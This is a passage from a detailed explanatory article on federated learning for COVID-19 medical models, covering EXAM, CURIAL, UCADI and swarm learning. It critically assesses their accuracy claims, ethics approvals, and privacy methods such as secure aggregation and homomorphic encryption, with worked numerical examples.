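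After training, the software also sent each site's best local model to all the other sites for testing. A local model reveals more than the global model does, because any trace of a patient in it comes from one known hospital and averaging has not diluted it. The fixed image network probably made it harder to reconstruct an X-ray from an update, but the blood results and other measurements were direct inputs to the part that the sites were training.

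Dayan and colleagues also tested having each site send only its largest weight changes, whether increases or decreases, after each round. Sending the largest 25% produced a model about as good as sending all the changes. Flores's announcement described the hospitals as sharing only a subset of weights, but the paper presents partial sharing as an experiment, so it is unclear whether the released model used it.

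The paper groups partial sharing with differential privacy, which is a mistake. Differential privacy depends on random noise, and choosing the largest changes involves no randomness. If one patient's very rare blood result pushes a weight up by 0.5 in a round when most weights move by less than 0.01, that change is among the largest, so the site sends it unaltered. Partial sharing would withhold only the small changes, which reveal less about the patient.

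EXAM's researchers cite Li and colleagues for the idea of sharing only the larger changes to the model. Li and colleagues found that sending 40% of the model this way barely reduced accuracy. They then added noise to the cut-off, to each change before comparing it with the cut-off, and to the value they sent. The noise provides the mathematical privacy guarantee, but it reduced accuracy. With noise, sending 10% of the model worked better than sending 40%, because each number a site releases uses up part of its privacy budget. EXAM tested the selection without the noise, which its paper mentions only as a possible variation.

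Sending fewer numbers gives an attacker less to work with. In the first practical attack that reconstructed images from updates, the images became unrecognisable once the sender withheld more than 70% of the changes, and EXAM's test withheld 75%. But according to *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021), that level came from tests against weak attacks and may not be safe against stronger ones. *CENSOR* (2025) also reports that withholding small changes does not always work. According to *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), a site has to protect the positions of the changes it sends as well as their values, because the list of weights that moved most also reveals information about the site's data. The system in that paper encrypts both and adds differential privacy separately.

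### Ethics boards and consent

Every institution in EXAM had ethics approval or an exemption. Ethics boards waived informed consent at all but two, a children's hospital in Washington and a veterans' hospital in San Diego, which had exemptions. The paper does not describe any site asking its patients for consent.

In the earlier version, Flores and colleagues wrote that the sites could largely skip a full ethics review because no patient data moved between the participants and the study posed minimal risk. The published version drops this explanation and lists each site's approval instead. If the earlier account is right, federation helped justify a lighter review.

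Waiving consent was easy to defend here because asking every past patient was impractical, as with England's GP records. Ethics boards also commonly waive consent for low-risk studies of old records, and this study's purpose was close to the reason the patients had come to hospital.

The argument that no data moved is weaker because it answers only one of a patient's possible objections. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, imagine a patient called James with a history of body dysmorphia, an obsession with flaws in one's appearance. He learns that his hospital has used his records to train a model that rates the attractiveness of people who have had nose surgery. Nobody outside the hospital has seen his records, yet he is horrified and his condition returns. They conclude that a hospital might not be entitled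 to use records without consent even if federated learning were perfectly private.

Few patients would object to a forecast of oxygen needs, so the example has little force against EXAM itself. But it does count against the argument that consent can be waived when the records stay in place, because a board that accepted this argument would have the same grounds for waiving consent in James's case. *Does Swarm Learning Solve Federation Opacity?* (Bak, Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises the tendency to treat federated learning as a technical fix for an ethical problem, and argues that using the data still requires a justification such as patient consent.

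Federated learning left the hospitals with more control over their records. A hospital that keeps its records can refuse the next project, whereas NHS England and UK Biobank could rely only on contracts once they had shared the data. But hospitals hold that power on their patients' behalf, and EXAM's patients had no say in how the hospitals used it.

Later projects have kept ethics review separate from where the data sits. In *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, which predicted outcomes for people with anal cancer, each of the 16 centres had approval to use its patients' records and sent the coordinator proof. The study also published whether each centre had obtained consent.

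### Errors the researchers could not examine

When a model fails, researchers usually go back to the cases it got wrong. DeGrave and colleagues could look at the X-rays, which is how they discovered that COVID-19 detectors relied on the letters at the edge of the image. Dayan and colleagues could not do this for EXAM at most sites. They report that their limited access left them without enough information to analyse the causes of failure, and that it also restricts any later analysis.

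Cooley Dickinson was the exception. A research centre at Mass General Brigham holds the records of the three independent hospitals, so the team could study them directly. Most failures there seemed to occur when measurements were missing, when movement had blurred the X-ray, or when patients were unlike those in the training data, such as the very young. The researchers could only guess whether the same explanations applied in Bangkok or São Paulo. The comparison of patients by race was also limited, because it covered only the five Boston-area sites and only Black and white patients were numerous enough to include.

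Hatherley and colleagues use the term "federation opacity" for this condition, in which nobody can inspect all the data that trained the model. They argue that it makes poor data hard to trace and leaves the model open to sabotage by a participant who submits corrupted updates. Bak and colleagues accept much of this but think that sites can reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand on standards for quality and labelling and checking their own records against them. Local staff may spot errors that a distant analyst with pooled data would miss. EXAM's sites used a shared list of measurements, but the team deliberately did not make their data uniform, so as to imitate real conditions. X-ray brightness, for example, varied widely between hospitals.

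A known fault in EXAM's training labels is that they record the oxygen patients received, which is not always the oxygen they needed. Early in the pandemic, many hospitals gave high-flow oxygen as a precaution, and the model may have learned to treat this as a sign of severe illness. In a pooled dataset, an analyst could compare patients with the same blood oxygen at different hospitals and look for hospitals that treated more aggressively. With the records spread over twenty institutions, each site would have to run the analysis on its own patients and report the results.

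Slow or broken internet connections kept some sites' updates out of some rounds. The researchers also had no way to predict how much a new site would improve the model, so they could not tell which hospitals were worth the expense of recruiting.

### Plans to use EXAM in hospitals

When the paper came out in September 2021, no regulator had approved EXAM and its developers said it was for research only. NVIDIA's *Medical AI Needs Federated Learning, So Will Every Industry*, published the same day, said Mass General Brigham planned to deploy the model soon. All the published results come from past records, but Mass General Brigham, Lahey Hospital and a research centre in Cambridge were also going to test EXAM on new patients as they arrived. No results from those tests appear to have been published, and there is no public evidence that doctors ever used EXAM to decide a patient's care.

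NVIDIA, which sells the processors the hospitals used to train the model, had a commercial interest in the project's success, and 22 of the paper's authors were NVIDIA employees who owned its stock. Ittai Dayan, the first author, had by then founded Rhino Health, which sells federated learning systems and was running the tests on new patients. The paper declares these interests, and NVIDIA published the model and code, so other researchers can check EXAM on their own patients. The interests help explain the tone of the publicity, with its "20 days" and its 16%, but are a weaker reason to doubt the measurements.

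Few federated models have got further than EXAM. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a 2026 review, found that only 13% of the studies it covered reported use in real clinical settings. Another review, *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, covered 22 studies of heart disease. Nine used real data from several sites, eight relied mainly on simulations, and only six tested the model at a site left out of the training. By 2021, EXAM had used real data from several sites and tested its model outside the training sites.

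Some of the remaining obstacles are organisational. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* describes a skin cancer project in which each experiment took several days because the images were large and the sites' computers were unequal. Staff also put considerable effort into setting up the network and tracking the experiments. The review recommends that hospitals agree in advance on who may start a training run, who approves an updated model, and who responds if it fails.

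## CURIAL: federated COVID-19 screening on cheap computers in UK hospitals

EXAM required powerful processors and staff who could run specialist software, which many hospitals cannot spare. Researchers at the University of Oxford tried to address this by giving four English hospital groups each a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, with the federated learning software already installed. They used these to train CURIAL, a COVID-19 screening test they had first built without federated learning. They reported a 27.6% gain from federation, but the earlier version had performed nearly as well when trained on one hospital group's patients.

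### The first version

An emergency department has to decide quickly where to put a patient who may have COVID-19. An infected patient on an ordinary ward can spread the virus, while isolating every suspected case ties up beds. During the first two waves, laboratory swab tests typically took 12 to 24 hours. Lateral flow tests were faster, but at Oxford's hospitals they detected only 57% of infected patients.

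CURIAL uses measurements that hospitals already take from almost every emergency patient, such as pulse, temperature, oxygen level and a standard set of blood tests, to estimate the chance of infection. The results of these measurements are usually ready within an hour. CURIAL is mainly meant to rule out COVID-19, so that a patient can go to an ordinary ward before the swab result arrives.

In *Real-world evaluation of rapid and laboratory-free COVID-19 triage for emergency care*, Soltan, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained the model on 114,957 pre-pandemic emergency visits to Oxford's hospitals and 701 visits by patients with COVID-19. Hospital groups in Birmingham, Bedfordshire and Portsmouth then de-identified their own records and sent them to a university server, where the team tested the model. The AUC was 0.878 for second-wave patients at Oxford and between 0.858 and 0.881 at the other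 three groups.

The team therefore pooled records only to test the model, which was trained on Oxford's patients alone. It worked about as well in the other three places, which was true of few X-ray detectors from 2020. Blood results may transfer between hospitals more easily than images because laboratories report them in standard units, and because they don't include lettering or body position, which a model can mistake for signs of disease.

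A simpler version, which needs only a blood count and bedside measurements, was tested in an Oxford emergency department between February and May 2021. Its results were ready a median of 45 minutes after the patient arrived, compared with 61 minutes for lateral flow tests and more than seven and a half hours for the laboratory test. It cleared 31 of 53 uninfected patients whom doctors had treated as suspected cases. However, only ten of the 436 patients with a laboratory result were infected, so the reported sensitivity of 87.5% has an uncertainty range of 53% to 98%. The doctors did not see CURIAL's results, so the trial could not show whether using it would have changed patients' care.

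### Training on Raspberry Pis

Soltan, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *A scalable federated learning solution for secondary care using low-cost microcomputing*, describe the federated version. Each device cost between £45 and £85. Oxford, Birmingham and Portsmouth trained the model, and Oxford, Portsmouth and Bedfordshire tested it on patients admitted in the second wave. For a hospital group that took part in training, the work had five steps:

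1. Staff extracted the records, removed the identifiers and copied the file onto the device.
2. They started the program by clicking numbered shortcuts on the desktop, following instructions sent by email.
3. The device converted the measurements to common names and units, and filled each gap with the median of the local patients.
4. It trained the model and exchanged weights with a coordinating server on Microsoft's cloud, which combined them by federated averaging, as EXAM's server had done. This went on for 150 rounds.
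5. When the study ended, staff removed the device's memory card and destroyed it.

A round took about 30 seconds, so all 150 would take about 75 minutes. The cheap computer could handle this because the model was tiny. It fed 27 measurements into a layer of ten units, so it had roughly 290 weights, while a network that processes X-rays has millions. Soltan and colleagues acknowledge that scans would need more powerful hardware.

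The model learned from far fewer patients than the 130,941 that the abstract lists for the federated training. Only 1,772 of the 130,941 had COVID-19. The software matched each of these with ten pre-pandemic patients of the same sex and ethnic group who were within four years of the same age, which gives about 19,500 records, and it held back a fifth of those for checking. The matching prevented the model from using age as a shortcut, as the X-ray detectors had done when their healthy examples were children.

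The team chose comparison patients from before the pandemic because many people in the first wave were never tested, and some of them were probably infected. But a model could then learn to tell 2019 from 2020 by changes in equipment or in who came to hospital, so the team evaluated it on infected and uninfected patients from the same months.

### What the 27.6% gain measures

The team trained both the small neural network and logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The table gives the AUC of each on second-wave patients, with the 2022 model for comparison.

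| Hospital group | Logistic regression, local | Logistic regression, federated | Neural network, local | Neural network, federated | 2022 model, trained at Oxford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.685 | 0.829 | 0.574 | 0.872 | 0.878 |
| Portsmouth | 0.731 | 0.865 | 0.622 | 0.876 | 0.858 to 0.881 |
| Bedfordshire | None trained | 0.878 | None trained | 0.917 | 0.881 |

The neural network's AUC rose by 0.298 at Oxford and 0.254 at Portsmouth, and the abstract reports the average, 0.276, as 27.6%. This percentage cannot be compared with EXAM's 16% because CURIAL's is an absolute gain and EXAM's is a relative one. CURIAL's relative gain would be 46%, and EXAM's absolute gain would be 12.5%.

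The local model's starting AUC of 0.574 is a bigger problem than the arithmetic because it is barely better than guessing. The 2022 model reached 0.878 at Oxford after learning from fewer of Oxford's COVID-19 patients (701, compared with 816). The two evaluations did not cover exactly the same admissions, but they overlap for most of the second wave. On this evidence, a better model trained only on Oxford's data would have helped Oxford at least as much as Birmingham's and Portsmouth's data did.

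The 2022 model used boosted decision trees, which often work well on tables of measurements. This method builds many small sets of yes-or-no questions, each correcting the errors of those before it. The local neural network probably hadn't trained for long enough. It made at most 50 passes through its data, while the federated network trained for 150 rounds, with up to 50 passes at every site in each round. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, beat the local network at both hospital groups, which also suggests that something was wrong with the network's training. The paper doesn't report a fairer comparison, in which the local network would have made as many passes as the federated one.

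The Bedfordshire results give a better idea of what the new version added, because patients there were not used to train either model and the two evaluations covered nearly the same people (1,183 and 1,177 admissions). The AUC rose from 0.881 to 0.917. The margins of error overlap, and part of the difference may come from the change of model type, so the gain from federation was probably no more than a few hundredths.

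The federated network was still a useful screening test. At Bedfordshire it flagged 130 of the 145 infected patients and 243 of the 1,038 uninfected ones. Of the 810 patients it cleared, 15 had COVID-19, or about one in 54, compared with one in eight of all admissions. The team had set the threshold to catch 85% of infected patients in first-wave data, but in the second wave the network caught 81% at Oxford and 77% at Portsmouth.

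### What the server received

The abstract's description of training and evaluation "without centralising patient data" is accurate for training, but Bedfordshire's whole extract went to the coordinating server, where the researchers repeated the evaluation to confirm the device's calculations. They also used data from 400 of those patients to find which measurements influenced the model most. Oxford's device was at the university rather than in the hospital, so those records had left the hospital group before training began.

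The devices also created new copies of the other groups' records on small memory cards. Soltan and colleagues recognise the risk of loss or theft, and asked sites to lock the devices away and destroy the cards afterwards. They write in one place that staff had made the data anonymous and in another that the devices held pseudonymised data. It is safer to assume the data were pseudonymised, because each record combined a patient's age, sex and ethnic group with a detailed set of blood results.

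The updates had little protection beyond restricted access to the server, which ran in an isolated part of Microsoft's cloud, accepted connections through one agreed port and was switched off between sessions. The paper reports neither secure aggregation, which would have hidden each site's update from the server, nor differential privacy. Andrew Soltan, the lead author, set up the server and also operated Oxford's device, so Birmingham and Portsmouth had to trust a fellow participant with their updates.

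Soltan and colleagues reasonably argue that the updates could reveal little, because the model had far fewer weights than each site had training records. Even Birmingham, the smallest training site, had nearly 4,000 records of 27 measurements, which about 290 weights cannot store. But this argument is about the records as a whole, and does not limit what an update could reveal about one patient with a very unusual blood result. It also works only for small models, so it would not apply to a network for chest scans.

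The study is also a weak test of whether federated learning persuades reluctant hospitals to take part, because all four groups had already sent de-identified records to Oxford for the 2022 evaluation and the new study ran under the same research approval. The study did show that staff without federated learning expertise could operate such a system. The team still had to find the right people in each organisation and explain the method to them, and it gave Portsmouth's security staff example messages to show what information left the hospital. Connections sometimes dropped and forced a restart.

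Keeping the records apart also limited the research. The team received only model weights and test scores, so it had to plan every subgroup analysis before training began. EXAM's researchers had the same difficulty when they tried to find out why their model failed.

### Which hospitals gain from a shared model

CURIAL's researchers did not train a model on all the hospitals' records together, so their study cannot show how well federated training performed compared with training on pooled records. Vaid, Jaladanki and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning of Electronic Health Records to Improve Mortality Prediction*, made that comparison with 4,029 COVID-19 patients from five hospitals of the Mount Sinai group in New York. Their models predicted death within seven days of admission from medical history, vital signs and laboratory tests. Each hospital's result below is an average over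 490 random splits of the patients into training and test groups.

| Hospital | Patients | Deaths within 7 days | Logistic regression: local / pooled / federated | Neural network: local / pooled / federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 1,644 | 118 | 0.693 / 0.791 / 0.772 | 0.750 / 0.792 / 0.786 |
| Morningside | 749 | 93 | 0.660 / 0.789 / 0.767 | 0.747 / 0.751 / 0.791 |
| Brooklyn | 611 | 148 | 0.791 / 0.816 / 0.793 | 0.822 / 0.823 / 0.829 |
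| Queens | 540 | 124 | 0.706 / 0.734 / 0.694 | 0.791 / 0.783 / 0.809 |
| West | 485 | 27 | 0.482 / 0.829 / 0.801 | 0.719 / 0.842 / 0.836 |

For logistic regression, the pooled model did better than the federated one at all five hospitals, by 0.02 to 0.04. For the neural network, the federated model did better at three hospitals (the paper's text reports two, apparently leaving out the small difference at Brooklyn). Federated averaging is meant to approximate training on pooled records, so a federated model that beats the pooled one by 0.04, as at Morningside, more likely means that the pooled model was badly tuned. Vaid and colleagues also suggest this, since they used the same network design throughout.

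Queens and West had similar numbers of patients, but federation affected them very differently. At West, where 27 patients died, the local logistic regression did slightly worse than guessing and the federated one reached 0.801. At Queens, where 124 died, the local model was slightly better than the federated one. A model that predicts deaths learns little from a hospital where few patients die, even if the hospital has many records. A diagnostic model has the same difficulty at a hospital with few infected patients.

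*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) found a similar pattern on a larger scale, using records of 17,022 patients from 21 hospitals across all five regions of Brazil to predict deaths. Federated learning raised the average AUC across hospitals by 0.002 for logistic regression, 0.060 for a neural network and 0.053 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined). The clear gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. At the two largest hospitals, the local logistic regression and neural network were slightly better than the federated ones.

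The biggest gain, 0.368 for the random forest, was at the smallest hospital, which had 86 patients. The researchers kept a fifth of each hospital's patients for testing, so this figure comes from about 17 people, and its margin of error runs from 0.09 to 0.63. At most of the 21 hospitals, the margin of error included zero. The averages also count every hospital equally, so the gain for a typical patient, who was treated at a larger hospital, would be smaller.

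Some hospitals lost accuracy with the shared network. At a state hospital in Luziânia, near Brasília, the federated neural network's AUC was 0.088 lower than the local one's, and the margin of error excluded zero. Wichmann and colleagues attribute this to patients or data that differed from those elsewhere, and advise every hospital to test a shared model on its own patients before relying on it. They argue that federated learning can make care more equal because small hospitals gain the most. The evidence supports that on average, but Luziânia's patients would have been worse off with the shared network. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists unexpected imbalances in accuracy among the method's drawbacks.

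The random forest lost accuracy at fewer hospitals, partly because the method doesn't average weights. The server divided 550 trees among the hospitals in proportion to their number of patients, so the hospital with 86 patients would have built about three. Each hospital sent in its trees once, and the server combined them into one forest. Wichmann and colleagues argue that sending whole trees exposes less than sending weights, but this is doubtful. A tree's tests (such as "is the platelet count below 143,000?") use cut-offs derived from real patients' measurements, and a detailed tree can end in a branch that describes one person. The study used no encryption and assumed that the hospitals and the server were honest. Its description also doesn't make clear whether the training ran on the hospitals' own computers.

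In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) simulated federated training on 54,446 blood samples from 25 English donation centres to predict iron deficiency from a routine blood count. The average AUC was 0.845 for local models and 0.872 for both federated models and models trained on pooled data. Federated training improved the result at 24 centres, and the remaining centre had the best local model.

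These three studies used the same kind of data as CURIAL, and their neural networks gained between 0.03 and 0.06 on average from federation. CURIAL's gain of 0.276 is several times larger, which is a further reason to attribute it to weak local models.

Large hospitals supply most of the patient data but gain the least accuracy, so they have less reason to spend staff time on the project than small hospitals, which contribute little data and benefit most. Large hospitals may still want to take part for the sake of research, or to get a model that works on patients unlike their own.

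### Why few hospitals run such systems

In *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, Santos and Keane (2026) complain that researchers use "federated learning" for very different kinds of work. They propose a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. A study is at level 1 if it splits one dataset into imaginary hospitals, and at level 2 if it gathers data from several real hospitals and then splits it again. At level 3, separate institutions keep their own records and train across their firewalls. Levels 4 and 5 add standardised data and automation, up to a model that keeps learning inside live hospital systems.

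By these definitions, CURIAL's training was at level 3, as was EXAM's. The Mount Sinai study was probably at level 2, since its researchers had all the records together for the pooled model. Santos and Keane want every abstract to include the study's level, which would take one sentence and show the difference to people who read only the abstract.

Most published studies are below level 3. Santos and Keane cite a 2024 review in which only 5.2% of healthcare studies involved a real application. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* covers 68 studies. Six trained across separate institutions, 34 divided data artificially, and 32 simulated the original hospitals, with a few studies in more than one group. In 36 of the 68, the only privacy protection was that the data stayed in place.

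Simulations leave out the work that takes the most time in a real project, such as getting approvals. Zhang and colleagues installed their platform at five institutions in Britain, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia, and it ran correctly on the institutions' networks. But live training had not begun as of their March 2026 paper because some of the institutions' approvals were outstanding, so they tested the method's accuracy on the English donors' data instead.

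The platform deals with problems that seldom come up in a simulation. One is confirming that a computer joining the project belongs to the stated hospital. Zhang and colleagues report that 87 of the 89 methods in their earlier review had no way to do this. Another is that a hospital's ethics approval can expire in the middle of a study. An ordinary system goes on using that hospital's patient records, which may make the whole study unlawful. The platform therefore checks before every round whether each hospital still has valid approval for that study, and leaves out any that does not.

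Hospital networks are another obstacle because many block connections from outside. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed the platform so that the hospital's computer always starts the connection. CURIAL's sites, however, sometimes had to change their firewall rules to let the server and the device communicate. Secure research environments are even stricter about which software may run and what may leave. A hospital that has moved its research data into one for safety may find it harder to join a federated project.

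*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) draws on five projects, two at American government laboratories and two that handled health data. It concludes that such projects most often fail because of a lack of coordination, and that contracts and approvals frequently take longer than the technical work, especially where the data is regulated. Researchers who want a shared model and the officials responsible for the data often have different incentives. CURIAL avoided much of this because its four hospital groups belonged to one health service and had worked together before. The computer, at £45 to £85, would therefore be only a small part of what a new group of hospitals would have to spend.

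Kotevska and colleagues also warn that two sites can use the same data format but mean different things by it. An oxygen level field might hold readings taken with a mask on at one hospital and without one at another, and the software would accept both. CURIAL's team reduced this risk by sending each group a data dictionary, but staff at each hospital still had to apply it correctly.

Running a federated model for years would be harder than training it once. Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026), in *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*, reviewed the literature on what this would take. They recommend recording which hospitals, software and settings produced each version of the model, trying a new version at a few hospitals first, and keeping the previous one ready in case accuracy falls. They also recommend that each hospital check the model on its own patients, because an average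 over all sites can hide a failure at one. In CURIAL's second-wave results, for example, the network caught about 80% of infected patients across the three groups but missed more than one in five at Portsmouth.

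## UCADI and swarm learning: keeping updates from the coordinating server

The hospitals in EXAM and CURIAL had to trust whoever ran the server not to examine their updates, which can contain information about individual patients. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from Google's work on phone keyboards. A model that predicts the next word usually has at least one weight for each word, and that weight changes only if the user has typed the word, so anyone who sees the update can list the words the user typed. A hospital model that takes diagnosis codes as inputs has the same weakness, because the weight for a rare disease changes only if the hospital has treated someone with it.

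Federated averaging needs only the sum of the updates, so cryptography can let the server calculate the sum without seeing the individual updates. UCADI, a study of chest CT scans from China and the UK, used this approach. Swarm learning instead removes the fixed server and has the sites take turns combining the models.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates without learning any individual update. In the federated averaging example, the three hospitals' contributions for one weight (number of patients multiplied by weight) were 360, 120 and 90, and the server needs only the total, 570.

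Before sending anything, each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number between 0 and 9,999, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its contribution and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps around at 10,000 as a clock does at 12, so 13,151 becomes 3,151. Suppose A and B share the mask 4,172, A and C share 8,619, and B and C share 6,403.

| Hospital | True contribution | Masks | Number sent |
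|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360 | + 4,172 + 8,619 | 3,151 |
| B | 120 | − 4,172 + 6,403 | 2,351 |
| C | 90 | − 8,619 − 6,403 | 5,068 |
| Total | 570 | 0 | 10,570, which wraps to 570 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel in the total. The server learns nothing from the individual numbers, because every possible contribution was equally likely to produce A's 3,151. The hospitals mask their patient counts in the same way, and the server divides 570 by the total of 1,000 patients to get the new weight, 0.57.

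A real model may need millions of masks. To keep the messages small, each pair of hospitals agrees on one short secret, which a random number generator expands into all the masks they need. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that with 1,024 phones and about a million weights, each phone would send 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. By their formula, twenty hospitals (the number in EXAM) would each send about 1.3 times as much as without masks.

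### When a hospital drops out

The masks cancel only if every hospital sends its number, and both EXAM and CURIAL had trouble with dropped connections. If C's connection fails, the server is left with 3,151 + 2,351 = 5,502, which is the true sum of 480 plus masks that C's number would have cancelled. Each hospital therefore splits the secret behind its masks into pieces beforehand and gives them to the others. A large enough group can rebuild the secret, but a smaller one learns nothing about it. If C drops out, the other hospitals send the server their pieces of C's secret so that it can subtract C's masks.

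This repair creates a new weakness. If C was only slow and its 5,068 arrives a minute later, the server can remove the masks and read the 90. A dishonest server could do the same by pretending that C had dropped out. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each hospital add a private random mask, which it also splits into pieces. For each hospital, the server can ask for the pieces of either the shared masks or the private mask. Honest hospitals never hand over both, so a late message always has one mask left on it.

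The number of hospitals that must help remove the masks depends on how much they distrust the server. More than half is enough if the server follows the rules but studies everything it receives. The threshold rises to two thirds if the server may lie about who has dropped out, and to four fifths if it can also read the memory of some participants' computers. The original protocol needs five rounds of communication, according to *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022). *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding the masks as a major bottleneck when there are many users. This bottleneck matters less for twenty hospitals than for thousands of phones.

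In a small group, a hospital can also use the total to learn about the others' contributions. If the total is 570, A can subtract its own 360 and learn that B and C together contributed 210. With only two hospitals, each would learn the other's contribution exactly. In CURIAL, secure aggregation would have hidden Birmingham's and Portsmouth's separate updates from the lead author, who ran the server. But he also ran Oxford's device, so he could still have worked out the sum of the two.

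### Encryption that allows adding

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) pointed out that an earlier system could leak local data to the server. They then trained neural networks using a form of homomorphic encryption that supports addition, and their system matched the accuracy of ordinary training on the combined data.

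UCADI used a method called Learning with Errors. In a much simplified version, the hospitals share a secret key, say 7, which the server does not have. To encrypt its contribution of 360, hospital A picks a random number, 5,213. It multiplies this by the key, then adds ten times its contribution and a small random error. It sends the random number and the result.

| Hospital | Random number | Result |
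|---|---|---|
| A | 5,213 | 5,213 × 7 + 3,600 + 1 = 40,092 |
| B | 1,846 | 1,846 × 7 + 1,200 − 2 = 14,120 |
| C | 3,070 | 3,070 × 7 + 900 + 2 = 22,392 |
| Total | 10,129 | 76,604 |

The server adds up the two columns and returns the totals. Each hospital then calculates 76,604 − 10,129 × 7 = 5,701, divides by ten and rounds to get 570. The rounding removes the errors, which are there to protect the key. Without them, anyone who correctly guessed one contribution could find the key with school algebra. In the real method the key is a long list of numbers, and nobody knows an efficient way to recover it from the encrypted messages. Each message also contains long lists of numbers, which makes it much larger.

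A dropped connection does little harm here, because the server adds up whatever updates have arrived. The weak point is the key, because if one hospital passes it to the server, the server can read every hospital's update.

### What encryption cost UCADI

The Unified CT-COVID AI Diagnostic Initiative (UCADI) used 9,573 CT scans of 3,336 patients from five hospitals in Wuhan and 18 in the UK (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *Advancing COVID-19 diagnosis with privacy-preserving collaboration in artificial intelligence*). The British scans came from the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database. The sites trained a neural network that examined 16 slices from each scan, and the server combined the sites' encrypted weights by federated averaging.

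Encrypting and decrypting took 2.7 seconds per round. Transmission added more time, because encryption increased the size of the model from 2.8 to 62 megabytes. Sending it over a typical international connection took 68.9 seconds instead of 3.1. If a site exchanged weights after each of the 100 passes through its data, encryption would add just under four hours to the whole training. That delay is manageable, but UCADI's network was small. If encryption enlarged a 100-megabyte network by the same factor, sending it would take about 40 minutes each way in every round.

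Bai and colleagues chose this method because it does not reduce accuracy, and they contrast it with "other encryption methods, such as differential privacy". Differential privacy adds noise and is not encryption. UCADI's method hides the updates from the server but does not protect the finished model as that noise would.

### Results in Wuhan and in the UK

The table compares the federated model with models trained in one place. The British counts are calculated from the published percentages and the size of the test set.

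| Test scans | Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | Trained at one Wuhan site (average of three) | 80.4% | 70.8% |
| Wuhan | Federated | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| UK | Trained on British scans | 70.3% (26 of 37) | 96.1% (99 of 103) |
| UK | Trained on British scans, with extra converted scans | 78.4% (29 of 37) | 96.1% (99 of 103) |
| UK | Federated | 73.0% (27 of 37) | 94.2% (97 of 103) |

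Federation helped a great deal in Wuhan. On the British scans, the federated model found one more COVID-19 scan than the model trained only on British scans, and raised two more false alarms. These figures don't support Bai and colleagues' claim that it "vastly" outperformed all the local models there too. The British model did better still when the team enlarged its training set by using software to make scans taken with contrast dye look like scans taken without it.

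The British test was also small, with 37 COVID-19 scans from 27 patients. The true sensitivity could plausibly be between 57% and 85%, and that range should probably be a little wider because some scans came from the same patient. Even 85% is well below the 97% in Wuhan, so the gap between the countries is unlikely to be due to chance.

Differences in the scans probably explain much of it. The Wuhan sites used three scanners with similar settings and no contrast dye. The British hospitals used more than 14 types of scanner with varied settings, and most of their scans involved dye, which changes how tissue looks. The main results are for scans without dye, which left 557 British scans for training and validation, compared with 4,664 from Wuhan. Because sites were weighted by size, the Wuhan data had the most influence on the shared model. The British COVID-19 patients were also older and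 more often male.

The Wuhan score may be somewhat too high. The COVID-19 scans date from January 2020 onwards, but some of the comparison scans go back to 2016, so the model could have learned to recognise changes in hospital practice. The team found that the image areas behind the model's answers mostly overlapped with the damage radiologists had marked, which makes a crude shortcut less likely. Tests at two more Wuhan hospitals did not settle the question because they included only COVID-19 cases and so could not reveal false alarms.

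The University of Cambridge's *New model improves accuracy of machine learning in COVID-19 diagnosis* reported that the model could diagnose the disease as well as a panel of professional radiologists. This holds for the Wuhan scans, on which the majority vote of six radiologists had a sensitivity of 90.0% and a specificity of 95.6%. The team did not make this comparison on the British scans because the law prevented it from showing them to radiologists in China.

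### Four sites, 23 hospitals

The announcement also said that the researchers had based the model on scans from 23 hospitals, which could suggest that all 23 trained it together. Soltan and colleagues, who built the federated version of CURIAL, object that the training used data from a single hospital group and a centralised British archive. The UCADI paper confirms this. Three of the four training sites were branches of Wuhan's Tongji Hospital, and the fourth was the whole British archive. The other two Wuhan hospitals took part only in testing.

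Bai and colleagues say they pooled the British scans because the hospitals had contributed very different numbers of scans and different mixes of patients. That is a practical reason, but federated learning is meant for hospitals like these. UCADI also gave the 18 British hospitals no additional protection, because their scans were already in the central archive.

The study did show that two countries could train a model together when neither could send its scans to the other. The Wuhan branches shared an ethics committee, so only the border between China and the UK separated unrelated institutions. Participants sometimes dropped out when their internet connections failed.

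Michael Roberts, who had led the Cambridge review of COVID-19 models and worked on UCADI, said in the announcement, "We've shown that encrypting medical data is possible". The study did something narrower, encrypting the model's weights while they travelled to and from the server.

### Swarm learning

Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues (2021), in *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning*, object to the central server for two reasons. It concentrates power in whoever runs it, and the project stops if it fails. Their alternative, developed by researchers in Bonn with the computer company Hewlett Packard Enterprise, has no permanent server. A round has four steps:

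1. A hospital that wants to join registers through a blockchain, a shared record that the members keep jointly. Only hospitals with prior authorisation can join.
2. Each hospital trains the current model on its own records.
3. The software elects one hospital as leader, and the leader merges the weights from all of them.
4. Every hospital receives the merged model, and the next round begins.

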